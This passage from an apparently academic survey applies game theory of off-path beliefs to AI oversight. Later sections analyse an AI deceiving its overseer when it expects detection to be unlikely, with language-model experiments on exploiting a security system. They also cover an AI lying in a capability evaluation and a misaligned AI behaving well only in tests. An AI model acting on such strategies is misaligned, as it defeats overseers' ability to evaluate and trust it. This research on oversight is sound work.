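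Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, answered with a proof that does not require rationality at positions nobody reaches. It assumes common knowledge at the start that players will choose rationally wherever they actually have to move. If the latest turn that play could reach under this assumption were not Ann's first, the player moving there would stop. The player who moved just before would have known this, and would have got more by stopping one turn earlier. Continuing would therefore have been irrational, which contradicts the assumption, so play cannot go past Ann's first turn. The argument is specific to the centipede game, and in other games Aumann's conclusion still needs the stronger assumption that players would also choose rationally at unreached positions.

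The proof is valid, and it shows that Ann cannot continue if there is common knowledge of rationality. But once Bob has seen her continue, he has to give up some part of that common knowledge, and the proof does not help him decide which part.

### Two opposite theorems

Halpern (2003), in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, recounts a round table on this question at a 1998 conference. Aumann stated the theorem that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies backward induction. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker then stated a theorem that it does not. Both were correct, though they seemed to be using the same definitions.

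The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example of Halpern's that shows how this can happen. Ann moves first, then Bob, then Ann again, and at each turn the player can stop the game or continue. The two always get the same payoff. With illustrative numbers, each gets 2 if Ann stops at once, 1 if Bob stops, 0 if Ann stops at her second turn, and 3 if nobody stops. Under backward induction, everyone continues. But suppose Ann plans to stop at once because she knows that Bob plans to stop if he gets a turn, and she prefers 2 to 1. Before play, Bob is sure that Ann would continue at her second turn. If she surprised him by continuing at her first turn, however, he would begin to doubt that she would continue again. If he thought the probability that she would was below 1/3, he would do better to stop.

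Whether Bob's plan is rational depends on which beliefs we use to judge it. Aumann uses what Bob knows before play begins, when he is sure that Ann would continue and so has no good reason to stop. Stalnaker uses what Bob would believe if his turn came, and by that standard stopping is rational. Both players are then rational at every position, and this is common knowledge, yet Ann stops at once. Halpern built a single model in which both theorems hold. In that model, Aumann's result requires assuming that a player who has ruled out another player's plan never starts to take it seriously after a surprise.

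Stalnaker (1998) concludes in *Belief revision in games* that the rationality of a choice depends on both the player's beliefs and their policy for revising them after a surprise. This seems right, since Bob chooses after seeing Ann's move and can hardly ignore it. But one such policy does support backward induction. Under it, Bob treats each position as the start of a new game and assumes that everyone will be rational from then on, whatever they did before. Independent trembles have the same effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this policy is acceptable after one deviation but less convincing when deviations are frequent or systematic.

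### Rationality as a working hypothesis

Battigalli and Siniscalchi proposed a more demanding policy. To state it, they need to describe beliefs after events of probability zero without using trembles, and they do this with a conditional probability system. Let $\mu(A\mid B)$ be the probability that a player gives to $A$ after learning $B$, where $B$ is the event that play has reached some position. For each such $B$, the system contains a probability distribution that gives $B$ probability 1. These distributions must satisfy

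$$\mu(A\mid C)=\mu(A\mid B)\,\mu(B\mid C)\quad\text{whenever }A\subseteq B\subseteq C.$$

This is Bayes' rule written without a division, so it still makes sense when $\mu(B\mid C)$ is zero. In the centipede game, let $C$ be the start, $B$ the event that Ann continues once, and $A$ the event that she continues twice. If Bob is sure that Ann will stop at once, both sides are zero whatever the value of $\mu(A\mid B)$. Bob must therefore have some belief after the surprise and update it by Bayes' rule from then on, but the system does not determine what that belief is. Each player has a separate system, so two observers may react differently to the same surprise.

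Strong belief supplies the missing restriction. A player strongly believes a hypothesis (for example, that another player is rational) if the player is certain of it at the start and remains certain at every later position compatible with it.

In a standard example, Ann can leave, which gives her and Bob 2 each, or enter a game in which both simultaneously choose B or S. If both choose B, Ann gets 3 and Bob gets 1. If both choose S, Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 3. If their choices differ, both get 0. In one subgame-perfect equilibrium, Ann leaves because both would choose S if she entered. But entering and then choosing S would give her at most 1, less than the 2 she gets by leaving. If Bob strongly believes that Ann is rational, then when he sees her enter he must conclude that she will choose B, so he chooses B too. If Ann expects this, she enters and gets 3.

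In the equilibrium where Ann leaves, Bob initially believes both that she is rational and that she expects him to choose S. Her entering is compatible with either belief alone but not with both, so if she enters, he must drop one. If he strongly believes that she is rational, he drops his belief about what she expects. Probability theory also allows him to keep that belief and conclude that she is irrational. Battigalli and Siniscalchi derive the intuitive criterion in a similar way, from strong belief in rationality combined with belief in the equilibrium path.

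They call their full policy the best-rationalization principle. After each surprise, a player attributes to the others the highest degree of strategic sophistication that still fits what they have done. In the first centipede game, a rational Ann might continue twice if she hoped that Bob would keep going to the end. If she also expected Bob to be rational, she would continue at most once, because a rational Bob stops at his last turn. If she expected Bob to have worked this out, she would stop at once. Bob begins by attributing the highest of these degrees of sophistication to her. When she continues, he falls back on the next highest and expects her to stop at her second turn, so he stops before then. He can explain her move by supposing that she underestimated him, without assuming that she slipped.

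Battigalli and Siniscalchi proved that this principle leads to the backward-induction outcome in every finite game in which each player sees all earlier moves and nobody is indifferent between two endings. However, the players' plans can differ from the backward-induction plans, as in one of Reny's games. It has the same moves as the first centipede game, but the five endings, in the same order, give Ann and Bob (3, 0), (1, 2), (2, 1), (0, 3) and (4, 0). Under backward induction, each player would stop at every turn, so if Ann continues by mistake, Bob should stop and take 2. But continuing once and then stopping gives Ann at most 2, less than the 3 she could have had by stopping immediately. Her only rational reason to continue is the hope of reaching the end and getting 4, so if Bob still believes she is rational, he should expect her to continue again. He should therefore continue and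 then stop at his last turn, which gives him 3.

So Bob should respond in opposite ways depending on how he maintains his assumption that Ann is rational. If he treats her move as a slip, he should expect her to play rationally from then on. If he treats it as deliberate, he must assume that her past play was rational too, which changes what he should expect her to do next.

The deliberate reading also depends on what else the players take for granted. In the game with B and S, suppose everyone assumes that a rational Ann would never enter. If she does enter, Bob cannot see her move as rational, so he may expect S and choose it himself, and Ann is right to leave. Battigalli and Siniscalchi avoid such cases by requiring a model that includes every belief the players could hold about each other. Battigalli and Friedenberg drop this requirement and find that forward induction in a particular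 context can allow outcomes that it would otherwise exclude. *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* (De Vito, 2025) uses infinitesimal probabilities to develop a version of strong belief for cautious players.

### Betting on positions nobody reaches

In Reny's game, Ann stops at once whether Bob plans to stop or to continue, so watching them play would never reveal his plan. One complaint about off-path beliefs is therefore that nobody can observe them. Economists normally find out what people believe by offering them bets. In *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games*, Siniscalchi (2022) explains why bets fail to reveal off-path beliefs under sequential rationality and proposes a stronger notion of rationality under which they succeed.

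In the equilibrium where Ann leaves because both players would choose S, an experimenter wants to learn what Bob thinks would happen if she entered. Before play, the experimenter offers him either a prize of 1 if Ann enters and chooses S, or a prize of 0.5 if she enters at all. Bob is certain that she will leave, so both options are worth 0 to him, and he may choose the second even if he is sure that she would choose S. Removing Ann's option to leave would make the bet pay out, but it would also change the beliefs the experimenter wants to measure, because Bob could no longer infer anything about her plans from her entry.

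Under structural rationality, players treat surprises as possible, however unlikely. Fix player $i$'s beliefs at every information set. A perturbation of them is a sequence of distributions $p^1,p^2,\ldots$ over the other players' strategies. Each distribution gives positive probability to the others playing in a way that allows each of $i$'s information sets, and the beliefs it implies there converge to those of player $i$. A strategy $s_i$ is structurally rational if there is a perturbation for which

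$$U_i(s_i,p^k)\ge U_i(t_i,p^k)$$

for every alternative strategy $t_i$ and every $k$, where $U_i$ is the expected payoff at the start of the game. If Ann enters with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$, and Bob is almost sure that she would then choose S, the first bet is worth about $\varepsilon$ to him and the second $0.5\varepsilon$. He therefore strictly prefers the first bet, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

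Structural rationality resembles Selten's perfect equilibrium, except that different perturbations may justify different strategies. It therefore does not commit the players to one theory of how surprises arise. Siniscalchi proved that a structurally rational strategy is optimal at every information set that the strategy itself allows play to reach. The converse holds for almost all payoffs, so the extra requirement that structural rationality imposes matters mostly when there are ties, as there are between Bob's two bets.

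Ann's beliefs about Bob are difficult to elicit through an ordinary bet because, if she leaves, Bob never moves and nobody can settle a bet on what he would have done. Siniscalchi's experimenter therefore asks all players to choose their bets and report complete plans before play. The experimenter then picks one player at random to play the game and carries out the others' reported plans. The selected player receives one of three prizes, each with equal probability: the payoff from the game, the winnings from the bet, or a small bonus for having followed the reported plan. The experimenter settles bets using the reported plans, which cover even positions that nobody reaches. Siniscalchi proved that structurally rational players who expect the same behaviour as in the original game will report plans that are optimal for them in that game and bet according to their off-path beliefs.

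This answers the complaint only for structurally rational players, since otherwise a player who assigns surprises zero probability has no reason to bet carefully. It also reveals what a player believes without showing that the belief is justified. Such a questionnaire would be easy to give to an AI system, but the bonus would presumably encourage truthful reports only if the system acts to obtain such rewards.

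### When is a surprise just a slip?

Consistency is a reasonable guide to beliefs after a surprise under four conditions: the game must be common knowledge, the players must share a prior, different players' mistakes must be independent, and a player's mistake must carry no information about how that player will act later. So far, judgments about how well AI systems and their overseers satisfy these conditions are based on inference from the theory rather than on experiments.

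In the disclosure game, the overseer knows every option the AI has and every goal it might pursue, but the overseer of a real system is unlikely to know them all. Trembles cannot account for the missing options and goals, because they only redistribute probability among positions already in the tree. If the overseer's model contains only aligned and misaligned AIs, the overseer has to attribute any odd action to one type or the other, even if a corrupted file caused it.

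A shared prior is also doubtful. Suppose two overseers agree that a misaligned AI is nine times as likely as an aligned one to make a certain odd move. If one starts with a 2 per cent probability of misalignment and the other with 20 per cent, the move raises these figures to about 16 and 69 per cent. Under the payoffs of the disclosure game, the first would approve the AI and the second would block it. Without a long record of comparable systems, neither has an obvious reason to adopt the other's prior.

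Independence is least plausible for copies of the same model. Suppose one copy writes a program and another reviews it, and each misses a certain kind of fault once in 100 times. If their misses are independent, both miss the fault once in 10,000 times. But if half of each copy's misses come from a flaw in their shared parameters, both miss it at least 50 times in 10,000. If the first copy misses a fault, the probability that the second has missed it too should then rise from 1 per cent to at least 50 per cent. As misses become rarer, this probability stays near one half if the flaw still causes half of them, whereas with independent trembles it falls to zero. An overseer with consistent beliefs would therefore trust the second copy too much after learning of the first copy's error.

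An odd action may also reveal a defect that will persist. Suppose an AI agent skips a safety check that it should always run. One system in 1,000 has a defect that makes it skip the check every time, while a sound system skips it by chance once in 100 times. After one skip, the probability of a defect is

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001+0.999\times 0.01}\approx 0.09,$$

and after two skips it is about 0.91. If sound systems skipped the check only once in 10,000 times, a single skip would raise the probability to 0.91. The more reliable sound systems are, the more strongly one lapse points to a defect. But an overseer whose model contains only independent slips would keep expecting the system to run the check, however many times it had failed to do so.

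A modeller can include the defect by making it a type with its own prior probability, and can treat a flaw shared by several copies in the same way. But shrinking the probability of a tremble to zero then causes the opposite error. The defect's probability stays fixed at 0.001, so in the limit a single skip makes the overseer certain of a defect. To get an answer like 9 per cent, the modeller has to keep trembles at a realistic rate, and someone has to estimate both that rate and the frequency of defects.

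## What if beliefs come from experience or from a mistaken model?

Past cases are the obvious evidence for how often sound systems slip or how common defects are, and Osborne's steady-state picture of equilibrium also relies on experience. But play only produces evidence about moves that somebody makes. After a thousand rounds, players may know the equilibrium path in detail and still have no idea what would follow a move nobody has tried.

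### Beliefs that nobody tests

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines an equilibrium that allows for this ignorance. Each player's strategy must be a best response to that player's beliefs about the others' play. Those beliefs must be correct along the equilibrium path but may be wrong elsewhere, whereas Nash equilibrium requires them to be correct everywhere.

Mistaken beliefs can bring back the outcome of the disclosure game in which both types of AI idle. Sequential rationality ruled it out because no belief could justify the overseer's threat to scrap the programme. But if the overseer would approve any work and both types of AI believe it would scrap everything, they idle for a payoff of 0.5 rather than risk −5. The overseer then never moves, so nothing contradicts the AI's belief, and the AI can go on idling indefinitely. An aligned AI that worked openly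 once would get 3 and discover its mistake.

Whether the AI tries working openly depends on how sure it is about the overseer's response and how much it values future payoffs. Suppose an aligned AI plays the game repeatedly, with a new programme each round. It thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the overseer always approves open work and a 90 per cent chance that it always scraps. Working openly once has an expected payoff of $0.1\times 3-0.9\times 5=-4.2$, which is 4.7 less than the 0.5 from idling. But with probability 0.1, the AI learns that it can get 3 instead of 0.5 in every later round. The experiment is worthwhile if the AI expects at least 19 more rounds and values them as much as the present one.

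Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *Superstition and Rational Learning*, study how many false beliefs survive when players can experiment. In their model, players live for many rounds, meet random opponents, start with beliefs that rule nothing out and update them by Bayes' rule. Impatient players don't experiment, so false beliefs about untried moves can last. Patient players try their own alternatives often enough that only outcomes of Nash equilibria remain. Their experiments also force opponents to respond to otherwise unseen moves, so keeping up an empty threat lowers the opponents' payoffs. If everyone sees all earlier moves, nobody is indifferent between their own options, and at most two players move, one after the other, patient learning leads to exactly the subgame-perfect outcomes.

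A false belief can survive when three players move in turn. In an example from *Superstition and Rational Learning*, each player can either pass or stop the game, which gives the player who stops a payoff of 1 and the others 0. If all three pass, each gets 2, and passing is the only subgame-perfect play. But patient players can also settle into an outcome where player 1 always stops. Player 1 has tried passing and knows that player 2 would stop. Player 2 would stop because they falsely believe player 3 would too. Player 2 would have to risk passing to correct that belief, but they move only when someone in player 1's role experiments, so they would rarely get to use what they learned.

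Fudenberg and Levine's main illustration is the Code of Hammurabi, which required accused people to leap into a river. If they drowned, they were judged guilty, and if they survived, their accuser was put to death. People who believed that the river spared the innocent were afraid to make false accusations. In the model, this belief can last because people can make accusations only after a crime, and crimes are rare. A belief that lightning strikes criminals would not last, because patient young people would commit a few crimes to see what happened. By the same logic, an AI that loses little by trying misbehaviour will soon correct a false belief about how its overseer responds. The overseer's false beliefs about which response works best can last as long as misbehaviour is rare.

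Laboratory experiments suggest that this kind of ignorance is costly. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, compare the money responders knowingly lose by rejecting ungenerous offers with the money proposers unknowingly lose when a different offer would have earned them more. The proposers' losses were three to five times as large. However, participants usually play only about ten rounds, too few to make trying different offers worthwhile.

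### Underestimating what a move reveals

In a self-confirming equilibrium, players are right about everything they observe, but people also misread what they observe. In auctions for oil leases, for example, the winner tends to be the company that most overestimated the reserves. Winning means the other bidders had lower estimates, and bidders who overlook this pay too much. In 2005, Eyster and Rabin modelled such bidders with cursed equilibrium, in which players underestimate how much other players' actions depend on what those players privately know.

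Fong, Lin and Palfrey (2023), in *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium*, extended the idea to games played in stages. A number $\chi$ between 0 and 1 measures the neglect. The player acts as if, with probability $\chi$, all types of the other player used the same average strategy, and otherwise each type used its true one. Applying Bayes' rule to this mistaken picture gives, after history $h$ and move $a$,

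$$\mu(\theta\mid h,a)=\chi\,\mu(\theta\mid h)+(1-\chi)\,\frac{\mu(\theta\mid h)\,\sigma(a\mid h,\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}\mu(\theta'\mid h)\,\sigma(a\mid h,\theta')}.$$

The new belief is a weighted average of the old belief and the correct posterior, with weight $\chi$ on the old belief. When $\chi=0$, the model reduces to sequential equilibrium, and when $\chi=1$, the player never learns anything about the other's type.

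In the disclosure game, suppose aligned AIs work openly and misaligned ones work closed. Closed work then proves misalignment, but a cursed overseer who sees it assigns misalignment a probability of only $0.1\chi+(1-\chi)=1-0.9\chi$. If $\chi$ is above 5/9, this is below 1/2 and the overseer approves. Each type can then work the way it prefers and get 3, so separation, which was impossible with a Bayesian overseer, becomes an equilibrium. It is also the only equilibrium. Fong and colleagues show that a cursed player's belief in any type never falls below $\chi$ times its previous value, even off path, so an overseer with $\chi$ above 5/9 can never become suspicious enough to block anything. This removes both pooling equilibria.

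Cursed players also update their beliefs when they hear the same information again, even though the repetition tells them nothing new. Fong, Lin and Palfrey (2023), in *A Comparison of Cursed Sequential Equilibrium and Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, describe a broadcaster who always truthfully announces which of two equally likely states holds. A Bayesian listener is certain after one announcement, but a cursed listener's belief in the announced state rises to $1-0.5\chi$ after the first announcement and $1-0.5\chi^2$ after the second.

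Fong and colleagues use as evidence two of Brandts and Holt's games that have different payoffs but the same pooling equilibria. In later rounds, 97 per cent of one type of sender sent the intuitive message in one game, and none did in the other. The theory predicts this reversal if $\chi$ is above 2/3, because receivers who learn almost nothing from messages respond to both messages in the same way, and senders then choose whichever pays better. Among the other type of sender, the share sending the intuitive message was similar in the two games, at 46.2 and 44.1 per cent. The theory correctly predicts no change for this type, but it also predicts that none of them would send that message. Brandts and Holt had already explained the reversal by supposing that receivers were naive, so the theory does more to make their explanation precise than to test it.

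Cohen and Li's *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022) models a different mistake, in which players draw correct conclusions from moves they have seen but neglect how moves they have not seen, including future ones, depend on what has happened. The model is motivated by experiments in which people often reason better about events they have observed than about hypothetical ones.

Fong and colleagues compare the two theories in a crisis between two countries. The first country is strong or weak with equal probability and can threaten the second, which either concedes or escalates. If the second escalates, a strong country attacks and a weak one backs down. The second country loses 1 if it concedes, loses 2 if it escalates against a strong country, and gains 1 if it escalates against a weak one. In sequential equilibrium, weak countries bluff half the time. If the second country is fully cursed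 in Fong and colleagues' sense, it ignores the threat and escalates, so weak countries never bluff. If it is fully cursed in Cohen and Li's sense, it correctly infers from a threat that the first country is more likely to be strong, but expects strong and weak countries to be equally likely to attack. Weak countries then still bluff, but with these payoffs they do so only about 19 per cent of the time.

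An overseer who made the mistake Fong and colleagues describe would learn too little from an AI's record. One who made the mistake Cohen and Li describe would interpret the record correctly but then expect aligned and misaligned systems to behave alike in the future.

### The best of a set of wrong models

Cursed players make one particular mistake about how others behave. Berk-Nash equilibrium, which Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced in 2016, covers mistaken assumptions in general. The player considers a limited set of hypotheses about how actions lead to consequences, and the truth may not be among them. With enough experience, the player comes to believe the hypothesis that best fits the evidence, even if it fits poorly.

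Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply this to AI systems. Let $Q(\cdot\mid a)$ be the true probabilities of the consequences of action $a$, and $Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)$ the probabilities under hypothesis $\theta$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how badly a hypothesis predicts. It is zero if the hypothesis is exactly right and grows as the predictions get worse. If the player takes each action $a$ with frequency $\pi(a)$, the hypotheses that fit best are

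$$\Theta^*(\pi)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_a \pi(a)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)\big).$$

An action is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it is optimal under a belief that best fits the results of always taking it. Actions the player never takes have zero weight in the sum that measures fit, so a hypothesis can be entirely wrong about them without fitting any worse.

In one of their examples, an AI can either agree with a user's false statement or correct it. The AI assumes that the probability of approval for agreeing and the probability of approval for correcting add up to 1. Suppose that they are really 0.8 and 0.9. An AI that always agrees gets approval 80 per cent of the time, concludes that correcting would get it only 20 per cent of the time, and keeps agreeing. An AI that always corrects users keeps doing so by the same reasoning. If both probabilities are 0.3,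 neither action is an equilibrium. Whichever one the AI takes, it gets approval 30 per cent of the time and concludes that the other would get it 70 per cent of the time, so it switches back and forth.

Xu and colleagues tested this on six language models from 2024 and 2025, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-5 Nano. The models had to maximise a satisfaction score over 50 rounds and saw the results of the last ten. They reliably corrected users only when corrections usually scored and agreement usually did not. When neither usually scored, they switched most often. This matches the theory, but it does not show that the models treated the probabilities as adding up to 1. A model that repeated whatever had just scored and switched after every failure would also switch most often when neither action usually scored.

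### When does an AI expect to get away with deception?

The main model in *Epistemic Traps* has an AI choose between honesty, which gives it a certain payoff $V_H$, and deception, which gives it $V_S$ if it succeeds and $V_F$ if the overseer detects it, with $V_S>V_H>V_F$. If the AI thinks the probability of detection is $p$, deception has an expected payoff of $(1-p)V_S+pV_F$. This equals $V_H$ at the critical probability

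$$p^*=\frac{V_S-V_H}{V_S-V_F}.$$

The AI prefers deception if $p$ is below $p^*$ and honesty if $p$ is above it. In the experiments, successful deception was worth 100, detection −100 and honesty 10, so $p^*$ was 90/200, or 0.45.

The AI considers only detection probabilities within a certain range. If it deceives, it sees how often the overseer detects it, and its belief moves to the value in its range closest to the true frequency. It learns nothing about detection if it stays honest, so every belief in the range fits the evidence equally well. Xu and colleagues assume that the true probability is above $p^*$, which makes honesty the better choice. The AI's behavior then depends on where its range lies.

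If every detection probability the AI considers is below $p^*$, it keeps deceiving however often it is caught. Suppose it considers only probabilities up to 0.1, while the overseer detects 90 per cent of its deceptions. The AI settles on 0.1, the closest value it considers, and expects an average payoff of 80 per deception, but actually gets −80.

If the range includes values on both sides of $p^*$, honesty is an equilibrium, but it depends on a belief that the AI never tests. An honest AI that happened to become more optimistic would have no evidence against its optimism and might try deception. Xu and colleagues therefore call its alignment brittle. Deception is not an equilibrium here, because an AI that kept deceiving would learn that the overseer usually detects it. They still count deception among the behaviours that could persist, because they use a broader concept, Berk-Nash rationalizability.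 It requires only that each surviving action be justified by some belief that fits the evidence from the surviving actions. This seems too pessimistic for an AI that remembers everything, because each deception would add to the evidence against deceiving, and a Bayesian learner would eventually stop.

If the whole range is above $p^*$, no belief the AI can hold makes deception worthwhile, so it stays honest even if the overseer never detects anything.

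To test these predictions, Xu and colleagues gave the same six models a choice between exploiting a security system and reporting honestly. They varied the true probability of detection from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Each setting had ten runs of 50 rounds, in which the models again saw only the last ten results. They measured the deception rate over the last 40 per cent of each run and used three prompts to set the range of beliefs.

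| Belief set by the prompt | Prediction | Deception observed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection below 10 per cent | Locked in | Nearly 100 per cent, even when detection was almost certain |
| Past frequency, kept between 10 and 60 per cent | Honest, but brittle | Intermediate, falling as detection rose, often still present above 0.45 |
| Detection above 90 per cent | Robustly honest | Close to zero, even when there was no detection |

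Xu and colleagues conclude that the results validate the theory, but they wrote much of what the experiment was meant to show into the prompts. In the optimistic prompt, they told the model that it rarely updates its belief, "even after failures". In the pessimistic prompt, they told it that safety was its highest priority, which changes its goals as well as its beliefs. A model that merely followed instructions would produce the same results, and the experiment did not separately measure the models' beliefs. In the middle condition, the short memory could explain the continued deception, since a model that stays honest for ten rounds no longer sees its earlier failures. The experiments therefore show that a prompt can make these models ignore evidence, but not that the models' own assumptions about the world keep them deceiving.

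The practical conclusion also goes further than the mathematics. Xu and colleagues argue that deception depends on the AI's range of beliefs about detection, not on the size of penalties, and recommend building systems that cannot form optimistic beliefs about their chances of being caught. But penalties change $p^*$. If the penalty for detection were 1,000 instead of 100, $p^*$ would fall from 0.45 to about 0.08. An AI that considers probabilities up to 0.1 would then no longer be locked into deception, because its most pessimistic belief would deter it. Making an AI permanently pessimistic would also make its honesty depend on a belief that may be false, and an AI that was good at estimating its real chances of detection might not keep that belief.

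### When the AI and the overseer are playing different games

In all of these models, the players agree on which game they are playing, even if they misjudge parts of it. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) drop this assumption in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*. A multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID, represents a game as a graph whose arrows show what each chance event and payoff depends on and what each player knows when deciding. In their extension, each player has its own diagram of the game and beliefs about the other players' diagrams, about what those players believe about its own diagram, and so on.

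In one example, an AI is undergoing an evaluation. Its capabilities are high with probability 0.1 and low with probability 0.9, and it reports one or the other. The human then decides whether to deploy it. The AI gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 otherwise. In reality, this is a test of honesty. The human can already see the AI's capabilities and gets 1 for deploying an AI that reported truthfully, −5 for deploying one that lied, and 0 for not deploying it. But the AI thinks it is a test for dangerous capabilities, in which the human sees only the report and gets 1 for deploying an AI with low capabilities and −5 for deploying one with high capabilities.

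In the game the AI imagines, there is an equilibrium where the AI always reports low capabilities and the human deploys it when it does. Deploying it gives the human $0.9\times 1-0.1\times 5=0.4$ on average, which is better than deploying nothing. In the real game, the human can see that a highly capable AI following this plan is lying, and does not deploy it. This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium of either game, because the AI would do better to tell the truth in the real game and the human would deploy the AI in the imagined one.

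Two objects, $S^H$ and $S^A$, are enough to describe all the layers of belief in this example. Each consists of a diagram and a statement of what each player believes. In $S^H$, the diagram shows the real game, the human is certain of $S^H$, and the AI is certain of $S^A$. In $S^A$, the diagram shows the imagined game, and both players are certain of $S^A$. Following these references gives the players' beliefs about each other's beliefs to any depth, such as the human's belief about the AI's belief about the human's belief. The human knows that the AI is mistaken, while the AI thinks that its version is common knowledge.

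Foxabbott and colleagues prove that such games have Nash equilibria but consider these equilibria unrealistic here, because they require players to respond correctly to strategies that their own beliefs give them no reason to expect. They propose using a finite number of layers of belief and working upwards from the deepest. At each layer, a player chooses the best response to what it thinks the others will do. In the example, the AI works out how the imagined human would respond and decides to report low capabilities. The real human can follow this reasoning and therefore expects the AI to lie.

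As with any other surprise, the AI then can't use Bayes' rule to update on the human's refusal. In the game the AI thinks it is playing, the human always deploys an AI that reports low capabilities, so the refusal had probability zero. If the AI had assigned even a 1 per cent probability to the honesty test, it would still have lied, but after the refusal it would have been certain that it was taking the honesty test.

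## What can tests show about an AI that cannot tell a test from real use?

In the last example, the AI knew it was being tested and was wrong only about what the test measured. A misaligned AI that knows when it is being tested can behave well until the overseer deploys it and then do as it likes, so the overseer learns nothing from its test record. The overseer may want to hide from the AI whether a task is a test. Developers can run many copies of an AI from the same starting state, or reset one copy after every task, so that the AI does each task with no memory of the others. If the tests also look exactly like real work, all the tests and the real task form a single information set. The AI then has imperfect recall, and results that assume perfect recall, such as Kuhn's theorem, no longer hold.

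### The absent-minded driver

The standard example comes from a 1997 paper by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. A driver leaving a bar must take the second highway exit to get home, for a payoff of 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, for a payoff of 0, and driving past both leads to a hotel, for a payoff of 1. The exits look alike, and the driver knows in advance that at either exit they will not remember whether they have already passed one.

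The driver's plan has to be the same at both exits. Always exiting gives 0 and always continuing gives 1, so tossing a coin in the bar to choose between these plans gives at most 1. Tossing a fresh coin at each exit is better. If the driver continues with probability $c$ each time, the expected payoff is

$$4c(1-c)+c^2=4c-3c^2.$$

This reaches its maximum of 4/3 at $c=2/3$. The two ways of randomising are therefore not equivalent here, although they would be under perfect recall.

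On reaching an exit, however, the driver may see a reason to change the plan, as Halpern and Pass (2022) explain in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*. Under the plan, the driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time. Weighting the exits in the ratio 1 to 2/3 gives a probability of 3/5 for being at the first and 2/5 for being at the second. Suppose the driver now considers a new value of $c$ for the rest of the journey. The expected payoff is $4c-3c^2$ from the first exit and $4-3c$ from the second, which averages to

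$$\tfrac35(4c-3c^2)+\tfrac25(4-3c)=1.6+1.2c-1.8c^2.$$

Keeping $c=2/3$ gives an expected payoff of 1.6, but switching to $c=1/3$ gives 1.8. Yet a driver who always reasoned this way would continue with probability 1/3 at both exits and get only 1 on average. Reaching an exit seems to change which plan is best, even though the driver already knew in the bar that they would reach one.

Piccione and Rubinstein's modified multiselves approach removes the conflict by letting the driver reconsider only the present move. The driver assumes that they will follow the original plan at the other exit. Exiting now gives an expected payoff of $\tfrac25\times4=1.6$. Continuing from the first exit leads to the second, where the plan is worth $\tfrac13\times4+\tfrac23\times1=2$, so continuing now also gives $\tfrac35\times2+\tfrac25\times1=1.6$. The driver is indifferent, so they have no reason to depart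 from the plan. Aumann, Hart and Perry defended this solution, but Piccione and Rubinstein thought it hard to justify the assumption that the driver cannot also change later moves.

According to *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2024) classified such solutions by how the agent forms beliefs and how it evaluates choices. The self-indication assumption weights each exit by the probability of reaching it, which gives the 3/5 above. The self-sampling assumption keeps the original probability of each complete journey and divides it equally among the exits reached on that journey. One-third of journeys end at the first exit and the rest reach both, so the probability of being at the first is $\tfrac13+\tfrac12\times\tfrac23=\tfrac23$. To evaluate a move, causal decision theory holds the move at the other exit fixed,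 while evidential decision theory treats both moves as one choice because the same driver makes both in the same state of mind.

The table shows the probability of continuing that leaves the driver with no reason to change it.

| Beliefs | Causal | Evidential |
|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Self-sampling | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Only two of the four combinations never give the driver a reason to depart from the best plan: causal reasoning with self-indication, as Piccione and Rubinstein proved, and evidential reasoning with self-sampling, as Oesterheld and Conitzer proved. A causal reasoner may still fail to find the best plan. Suppose the payoffs were 1 at the first exit, 0 at the second and 3 at the end. Always continuing would be best, but a driver who planned always to exit would be sure of being at the first exit. They would expect to take the second exit and get 0 if they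 continued, so they would take 1 now. Oesterheld and Conitzer also asked which combinations protect an agent from accepting a series of bets that together guarantee a loss, a weaker requirement than keeping to one's plan.

Halpern and Pass extend sequential equilibrium to such games. In their version, players commit to a strategy before the game, but the strategy must be optimal even at information sets that play under it never reaches. They define beliefs as the probability of reaching each position, not of being there now. For the driver, these probabilities are 1 and 2/3, which add up to more than 1. The driver then compares plans from the first position that play reaches in the information set, which means maximising $4c-3c^2$ again, so the driver keeps the original plan.

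Their definition also excludes changes of plan that a forgetful player could not carry out. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, chance picks left or right with equal probability. The player sees the result and can either stop, for a payoff of 2, or continue. A player who continues forgets the result and has to guess it. A correct guess gives 3 after left and 4 after right, and a wrong guess gives −6 after left and −2 after right. The best plan is to stop after left, continue after right, and guess right, for an average of 3. On seeing left, the player would rather continue and guess left. But guessing left after left while still guessing right after right requires the memory the player lacks. The usual definition of sequential equilibrium allows this change of plan, so the game has no sequential equilibrium under it.

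### The deceptive alignment game

Chen and colleagues apply imperfect recall to AI testing in what they call the deceptive alignment game. As in the disclosure game, only the AI knows whether it is aligned or misaligned. The overseer gives it $N$ tests and then decides from its record whether to deploy it on a real task. In each test and in the real task, the AI takes either a good action, which the overseer prefers, or a bad one. Only the real task affects payoffs. The good action there gives the overseer and an aligned AI $G$, and the bad action gives them −1. A misaligned AI gets $R$ from the bad action and −1 from the good one. Everyone gets 0 if the overseer does not deploy the AI, so a misaligned AI would rather not be deployed than take the good action, which Chen and colleagues chose as the worst case.

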